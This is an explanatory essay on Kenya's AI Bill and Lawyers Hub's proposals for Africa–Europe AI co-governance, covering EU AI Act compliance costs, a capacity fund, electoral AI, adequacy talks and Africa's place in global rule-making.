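Kenya now has a national AI strategy for 2025–2030 and a draft policy on AI and emerging technologies, which the ICT ministry opened to public comment in July 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). If the Senate follows its committee, it will finish another document before creating a regulator, the order Lawyers Hub complains about. That order can be defended. CIPIT had already objected that the Bill came before the national policy that should have been its foundation, and a policy could settle which uses of AI in Kenya are dangerous enough to regulate. But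 the policy could then become a reason to keep waiting.

### What the EU AI Act costs, and who pays

Lawyers Hub also objects to the cost of complying with European rules. According to iAfrica's summary of the 2026 report, the provider of a high-risk system would initially spend €193,000 to €330,000 to comply with the EU AI Act, and more than €400,000 with annual maintenance included. The report calls this a structural burden on African firms and governments that had no part in writing the law.

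The figures match those in a 2021 study that Andrea Renda and colleagues, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, prepared for the European Commission. In that study, the range is the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch, meaning a company's written procedures for things like testing, data handling and dealing with faults. They estimated upkeep at about €71,400 a year. Adding one year of upkeep to the top of the range gives €401,400, which would explain the "above €400,000".

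A company can use one quality management system for several AI products, so the figure is not a charge for each product. A company that already has such a system pays much less. The study separately estimated the costs of other duties, such as documenting each AI system. Its numbers are rough because it was based on the Commission's first draft of the Act, which came three years before the final law.

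The EU AI Act doesn't apply to a Nairobi company that scores borrowers for Kenyan lenders and has no customers or users in Europe, so the Act costs it nothing. The company does have to follow Kenya's Data Protection Act, which gives some protection against automated decisions. Under the Kenyan Bill it would have been high-risk because it works in finance, and it would have had to pay for assessments and record-keeping. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of that cost. The European figure is a poor substitute because the Senate's summary doesn't list a quality management system among the duties.

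Now suppose the company sells its software to a bank in France for scoring borrowers there. Credit scoring of individuals is a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, and the Act covers companies that sell into the EU wherever they are based. The company would need a quality management system, technical documentation, a formal check that the software meets the Act's requirements, and a representative in the EU. On the 2021 figures, a company with no quality management system would spend about €264,000 to €401,000 on one in the first year, including upkeep. That would be between half and four-fifths of its revenue if it earned €500,000 a year in Europe, or 3 or 4% if it earned €10 million.

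The cost is therefore a serious obstacle for small African exporters, but much less of one for the many companies that sell only at home. This supports Lawyers Hub's case for a say in European rules, but it is a weak argument against an African risk-based law, which could use the same four classes with duties that cost less to meet.

African exporters also have more time than they expected. The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024, as Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) notes, but its duties start in stages. The bans began in February 2025, and most high-risk duties were due in August 2026. The EU's simplification package, the Digital Omnibus, delays the duties for uses such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028. Gichana sees the package as a sign that Europe finds parts of the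 Act too burdensome, especially for startups. If Kenya had passed its Bill in 2026, Kenyan lenders could have faced high-risk duties before French lenders.

### Lighter rules or binding ones?

Critics of the Bill often point to the UK and Singapore. The UK has no general AI law. Its existing regulators apply common principles, such as safety, fairness and accountability, in their own fields. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework is voluntary guidance for companies on reviewing how they use a system and what controls they have. It does not sort systems into fixed legal classes.

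Gichana (2026), in *Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*, argues that something similar would suit Kenya better. Banks and telecoms companies there already use AI to detect fraud and score credit, and heavy legal duties could keep newcomers out. The Central Bank of Kenya already supervises how banks adopt new technology, so an AI Commissioner might duplicate its work. *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa*, an academic article on policy in the region, warns more broadly that new AI laws can duplicate existing regulators, overlook powers that governments already have and make officials more dependent on consultants.

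The small size of many Kenyan businesses strengthens this argument. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, a commentary by the law firm Oraro, cites official figures showing 18.1 million informal workers in 2025, most of them in small or very small businesses. A trader who uses an AI tool to sort loan applications can't commission a human rights assessment.

But the British approach needs capable regulators in every field, and Kenya lacks them in some. The Central Bank could probably examine a credit model, but it is less clear who would examine software that screens job applicants or grades pupils. Singapore's approach depends on companies choosing to comply, and the worst offenders are unlikely to do so.

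The case for a binding law is that people need something they can enforce. A national strategy doesn't give someone refused a loan a right to an explanation or anyone to complain to. The High Court petitioners made this point about high-risk AI. Ngugi thinks the committee's worries about startups are reasonable but still regards the lack of an AI law as a real gap. *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules*, from the European think tank ECDPM, recommends the EU AI Act as a guide for assessing how high-risk systems, such as biometric identification, affect fundamental rights.

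Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u take a position close to Lawyers Hub's. They write in Stuff, a South African technology outlet, that the bills in Kenya and Ethiopia both adopt the EU's risk-based approach, and that the approach isn't inherently a problem. But they worry that African states keep copying European law without considering local conditions, and suggest this may be why data protection rules work poorly in practice. On this view, Kenya could keep the four classes if it decided for itself what belongs in them.

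The Bill already offers a possible compromise by letting the Commissioner delegate any power to another regulator created by an Act of Parliament. The Central Bank could then check credit-scoring systems, the data protection authority could handle complaints about profiling, and a small AI office could cover the rest. Borrowers would have binding rights, and lenders would deal mostly with a regulator they already know. The Central Bank would still need people who can test a credit model, so Lawyers Hub's point about funding would still apply.

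## What does it want from Europe and from global rule-making?

Lawyers Hub wants African institutions to write AI rules jointly with Europe, which it calls co-governance. It objects that the EU wrote its AI Act without African input, even though African companies that sell into Europe have to comply with it. Its May 2026 report, *Africa–Europe Cooperation on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, makes five proposals for changing the relationship. None appears to be in place as of early December 2026, but Kenya is close to a deal with the EU on data transfers, the subject of one proposal.

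### More regulators, little influence

According to the report, about 45 data protection laws and 39 working authorities have given Africans little say over global AI rules. The figure of 45 is plausible, although *Operationalizing Comprehensive Data Governance in Africa* (Okolo, 2024) counted 36 of the African Union's 55 member states with data protection rules. New laws or a different way of counting could explain the gap.

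Gichana links the lack of influence to a shortage of money and staff. European and North American regulators can afford technical audits and years of work on standards, while most African authorities can't. Tech Policy Press' *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices* instead ties influence to market size and control of infrastructure, as with the Brussels effect. If that is the main reason, better-staffed African authorities would enforce the law better at home but gain little influence abroad.

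But market size can't fully explain a country's influence. Critics of Kenya's AI Bill cite Singapore's voluntary framework as a model, though Singapore has only about six million people. A country can also gain influence by writing rules that others want to borrow, which requires capable officials more than a large market.

### Data colonialism and three powers

Lawyers Hub describes the spread of AI as a modern scramble for Africa, with data colonialism as one of its main dangers. In Gichana's account, Africans produce data when they farm, borrow, see a doctor or shop online, but foreign companies store and process much of it on their own infrastructure, under contracts drafted abroad, and take most of the profit. The comparison with colonialism is loose, because African businesses often choose a foreign cloud service for its price or quality, though they have few local alternatives. According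 to Lawyers Hub's governance index, Africa has 18% of the world's population but under 1% of its data-centre capacity.

The index also covers data labellers, for whom the 2024 survey recommended nothing. It found no national AI strategy that explicitly addresses their working conditions. Lawyers Hub now urges African states to ratify a convention on platform work that the International Labour Organization adopted in June 2026. This is an improvement, but the convention may not help labellers employed by ordinary outsourcing firms.

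The report describes three powers competing to set the rules. The United States favours market-led governance, and a July 2025 executive order made it policy to export American AI technology. China builds infrastructure in Africa through companies such as Huawei and Alibaba Cloud, while regulating AI strictly at home. The EU offers a model based on rights.

African governments can draw on the US, China and the EU at once, for example by running American software over Chinese equipment under a European-style law. *The Brussels effect in Africa*, a journal article on data transfers, sorts African countries' rules into open, conditional and control models, which it associates with the US, the EU and China respectively. Kenya deals with several powers at the same time. On 17 November 2026 the University of Nairobi hosted a forum on AI governance with Chinese participants (allAfrica, *Nairobi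 Forum Puts Africa's Voice At Centre of Global Ai Governance Debate*, 2026). Within a week, Kenyan officials were in Brussels for talks with the European Commission.

The largest cloud companies are American and Chinese, so Europe is an odd place to look for a remedy to data colonialism, and none of the five proposals would change who owns the data centres. Europeans do share some of the blame, though. In an ECDPM commentary, Melody Musoni and Verengai Mabika complain that European companies in Africa have put GDPR compliance ahead of local law.

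### A dialogue between regulators

The first proposal is an AU–EU AI Regulatory Dialogue, in which African and European data protection authorities would meet regularly. The African Union, the European Commission and the authorities would have to agree to it. This is probably the easiest of the five proposals, since regulators can meet without changing any law.

The proposed membership is a problem because a dialogue limited to data protection authorities would leave out many of the officials who decide how the EU's AI Act works in practice. Market surveillance authorities enforce much of the Act, and the Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models.

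Musoni and Mabika write that the AU–EU summit of November 2025 produced no operational framework for AI governance, and that its declaration didn't mention the African Union's main AI and data frameworks. A ministerial statement six months earlier had promised to align the two unions' approaches. Since the report came out, cooperation has mostly been about topics other than AI governance. Digital Watch's *EU and Africa deepen cooperation on AI investment and digital infrastructure* describes an event about investment, and The Brussels Times' *AU–EU partnership targets AI for tackling health, food security, and sustainability* (2026) reports an online meeting in October about AI in scientific research.

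Kenya has its own digital dialogue with the EU. According to the European Commission's *EU and Kenya hold successful digital dialogue*, they launched it in March 2026 and met again in Brussels on 23–24 November, when they discussed AI, data transfers and online safety, and agreed to explore a computing facility that Kenyan startups and researchers could use. Bilateral talks like these are faster than talks between two continents, but they leave out African countries that Europe has less reason to court, and they make it easier for the EU to deal with each government separately.

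### A $200 million fund

Lawyers Hub proposes an Africa AI Governance Capacity Fund of $200 million over five years, or $40 million a year. Split evenly, that would be about $1.03 million a year for each of the 39 working data protection authorities, or about $740,000 a year for each of Africa's 54 countries. Each share would be smaller if the fund also paid for research or training elsewhere.

A million dollars a year could pay for a small technical team in most African countries, which would matter a great deal to an authority with no one able to test an algorithm. The authority would still have fewer resources than its European counterparts. Ireland's data protection regulator, which supervises many of the largest technology companies for the EU, has a budget of more than €25 million a year.

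Donors would have to agree to fund the request, and none is known to have pledged money. The request is small compared with other plans. News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* discusses a proposed investment fund 300 times as large. That fund's oversight council missed its first deadline for naming members.

The fund's five-year limit is a bigger concern than its size. The African Observatory on Responsible AI's *Submission to the UN call for written input* describes a cycle in which African AI initiatives start from nothing, run out of money and collapse, and then someone starts again. An authority that hired engineers with the fund's money could lose them in the sixth year. The fund could avoid this by paying a smaller share of salaries each year, on condition that the government pays the rest.

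### Elections in 2027

An AU–EU Electoral AI Protocol would come next, in time for Africa's 2027 elections. Gichana says its purpose is to protect against disinformation made with AI. *Artificial intelligence for electoral administration and management* (Musoni, 2024) had already proposed that Africans and Europeans work together on AI in elections, with voter education in local languages and a role for technology companies in monitoring social media.

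A useful protocol would also have to cover election officials' own use of AI, because a chatbot that gives the wrong polling date can do harm even if no one intends to deceive. International IDEA's *What does electoral AI look like in practice?* gives the examples of Nigeria's system for accrediting voters and a WhatsApp chatbot that Kenya's electoral commission developed for voter education.

The two unions, national electoral commissions and, in practice, the big platforms would have to cooperate. EU law already requires large platforms to assess risks to elections, but only within the EU. A protocol could include a request for platforms to offer African electoral commissions similar help, such as a named contact who can act on a fake video within hours.

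No protocol has appeared, and little time is left before Nigeria votes in early 2027 and Kenya votes that August. The EU is preparing guidance on AI in elections for its own use, according to MLex's *Online services to get crisis protocol, AI poll guidance*. Kenya could still adapt that guidance before its vote, though Africans would again be taking a text that Europeans wrote.

### A say in adequacy decisions

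An adequacy decision is an EU finding that another country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. Without one for Kenya, a French insurer that wants a company in Nairobi to handle its claims normally has to sign special contract clauses and check whether Kenyan law would undermine them. With one, it could send the data much as it would to Germany.

Lawyers Hub wants Africans to take part when the EU decides whether a non-EU country's data protection is adequate. The European Commission makes that decision, as its *Data protection adequacy for non-EU countries* explains. It must first get an opinion from Europe's data protection regulators and the approval of member states. African regulators could submit evidence or attend as observers if the Commission invited them. Giving them a formal vote would require a change to the GDPR, which the European Parliament and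 member states are unlikely to accept.

Progress here has been faster than on the other proposals. On 16 November 2026, EU justice commissioner Michael McGrath and Kenyan data commissioner Immaculate Kassait announced an advance towards mutual adequacy between the EU and Kenya, the first arrangement of its kind with an African country (McGrath and Kassait, *Joint press statement*, 2026). The technical talks are over and both sides are starting formal adoption, so the arrangement is not yet in force. Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* (2026) says it would let personal data move freely and securely in both directions.

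Because the arrangement is mutual, Kenya also has to decide whether Europe's protection is good enough. This is closer to co-governance than the usual procedure, in which only the EU assesses the other side. But Kenya is negotiating for itself, and the talks began in 2024, so Lawyers Hub can't take credit for them.

The deal is also hard to reconcile with Lawyers Hub's other arguments. The EU asks for protection "essentially equivalent" to its own, which rewards countries whose laws resemble the GDPR. Lawyers Hub uses the GDPR as its main example of copying syndrome. Unrestricted data transfers would bring Kenyan companies business, but they would also make it easier to move Kenyans' data to Europe, where European companies could profit from it.

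### Research led by Africans

The last proposal is a joint research consortium with African principal investigators. Their role matters because principal investigators usually choose the questions, hire the staff and control the budget. Universities could form such a consortium themselves if the EU, a foundation or an African government paid for it.

A new project on African AI governance, led by Germany's University of Bremen and funded by a German foundation, shows what Lawyers Hub wants to change. ZeMKI, a media research centre at the university, describes "AI Pan-Africanism" as a four-year project meant to counter digital colonialism. Media Rights Agenda's *University of Bremen Leads Collaboration with MRA, 2 Other CSOs* gives the grant as €1,873,314 and names three partner organisations, based in Nigeria, Ghana and South Africa. These partners may still have plenty of influence over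 the work.

African-led funding exists on a smaller scale. ICTworks' *Digital Technology Research in Africa* advertised a 2026 call for AI consortia of at least three institutions from three African countries. African universities could lead the consortia. Each member could request up to CA$300,000 over up to three years, so a three-member consortium could get at most CA$900,000.

### How far is Africa shut out?

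Lawyers Hub is right that rich countries negotiated the OECD's AI principles and that no African country belongs to the organisation. The principles, adopted in 2019, are a non-binding recommendation, though press coverage of the report wrongly described the OECD's AI bodies as setting binding standards. Countries outside the OECD can also sign up to the principles, as Egypt did in 2021. Senegal belongs to the Global Partnership on AI, which merged with the OECD's own AI work in 2024. The OECD also co-hosted the March 2026 meeting on AI in Nairobi with AFD and the British and Kenyan governments, according to AFD.

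The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, does make binding law. Its AI convention is open to countries outside Europe, but no African country was among the 11 non-member states that helped negotiate it or the signatories on the first day, in September 2024. According to the Council of Europe's *African engagement in global AI governance* (2025), the organisation held a workshop on the subject in Paris in February 2025, with support from the French foreign ministry. It was scheduled to start half an hour after a signing ceremony for the convention. By then Africans could discuss the treaty or join it, but not change its text.

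African states have joined Council of Europe treaties before. Cabo Verde, Mauritius, Morocco, Senegal and Tunisia are parties to Convention 108, its data protection treaty, which Europeans wrote in 1981. They sit on the committee that oversees the treaty, so joining late still brings some influence.

The claim of exclusion is weakest at the United Nations, where African countries have 54 of the 193 seats. All of them could attend the Global Dialogue on AI Governance of 6–7 July 2026, and Bonyo co-chaired its human rights cluster. But the UN set it up for discussion, without the power to make binding rules. Attendance also doesn't guarantee influence. Research ICT Africa's *Learning from the Just AI Conference* (2026) says wider participation in that year's AI summit in India helped shift attention towards development, but academics and civil society still had little control over agendas or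 decisions.

African governments can also adopt shared rules without an invitation. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework* that six countries have done so. The advocacy organisation Niyel led the initiative and announced it on 6 July on the sidelines of the UN Dialogue. In its index, Lawyers Hub concludes that most African countries are too small to control their own computing, data infrastructure and rules, and that groups of neighbouring countries have a better chance.

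### Joint rules with Europe, or a floor set by the UN?

Musoni and Mabika also want Africa and Europe to write a framework together. They would use the EU AI Act as a guide to rights assessments, but otherwise want Africa to set its own agenda and adapt what suits it. To help African exporters, they suggest supervised trials where exporters can test their products and show that they meet EU requirements.

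The African Observatory on Responsible AI, which consulted experts from across the continent, looks to the UN instead. It opposes detailed global rules and prefers frameworks that each country can adapt to its own conditions. It also wants enforceable minimum standards and a global convention with red lines based on human rights. These positions are compatible if the convention bans a few dangerous uses and leaves the rest to national law. Getting the US, China and the EU to agree on the bans would be much harder than starting a dialogue with Brussels.

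The Observatory would also rather strengthen existing African bodies than create new ones. Lawyers Hub could follow that advice by having its fund and dialogue work through the existing network of African data protection authorities. A public record of whose input shaped each final decision, which the Observatory also suggests, would make co-governance easier to check. Most of what Lawyers Hub proposes is money, meetings and research, and only the adequacy reform would bring Africans into a formal EU decision. Without a duty on Europe to answer African proposals, co-governance could amount to no more than consultation.

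### French money

One objection to this case against dependence on Europe is that a French public agency, AFD, supported it, and that its remedy is more outside money. AFD says the report calls for support from development finance institutions. AFD is one of these, so it could gain work and influence if donors took the advice. AFD's presentation of the report is also more favourable to Europe than Lawyers Hub's. Lawyers Hub counts the EU among three powers competing to impose their rules, whereas AFD names only China and the US as dominant and offers cooperation as a "third path".

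The funding doesn't seem to have kept criticism of Europe out of the report, which attacks the EU AI Act for its cost and for the absence of Africans from its drafting. Foreign funding is also normal in this field. The Global Center on AI Governance thanks Canadian and British public funders for supporting its Global Index on Responsible AI. The center's annual report also appears to list Google as the partner for training African data protection authorities. For a regulator, help from a company it may have to investigate is probably more worrying than a French grant.

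The best reply is that a fund can take European money without giving up control, if it has an African board that chooses the projects, publishes the accounts and can refuse conditions. No description of the proposed fund specifies who would run it, so it isn't clear that Lawyers Hub's version would have such a board.

African governments could strengthen their position by paying part of the fund's cost. Half would be $20 million a year, or about $370,000 per country if all 54 shared it equally. Kenya, whose national budget is over $30 billion, could easily afford that, and richer countries could cover the poorest countries' shares.
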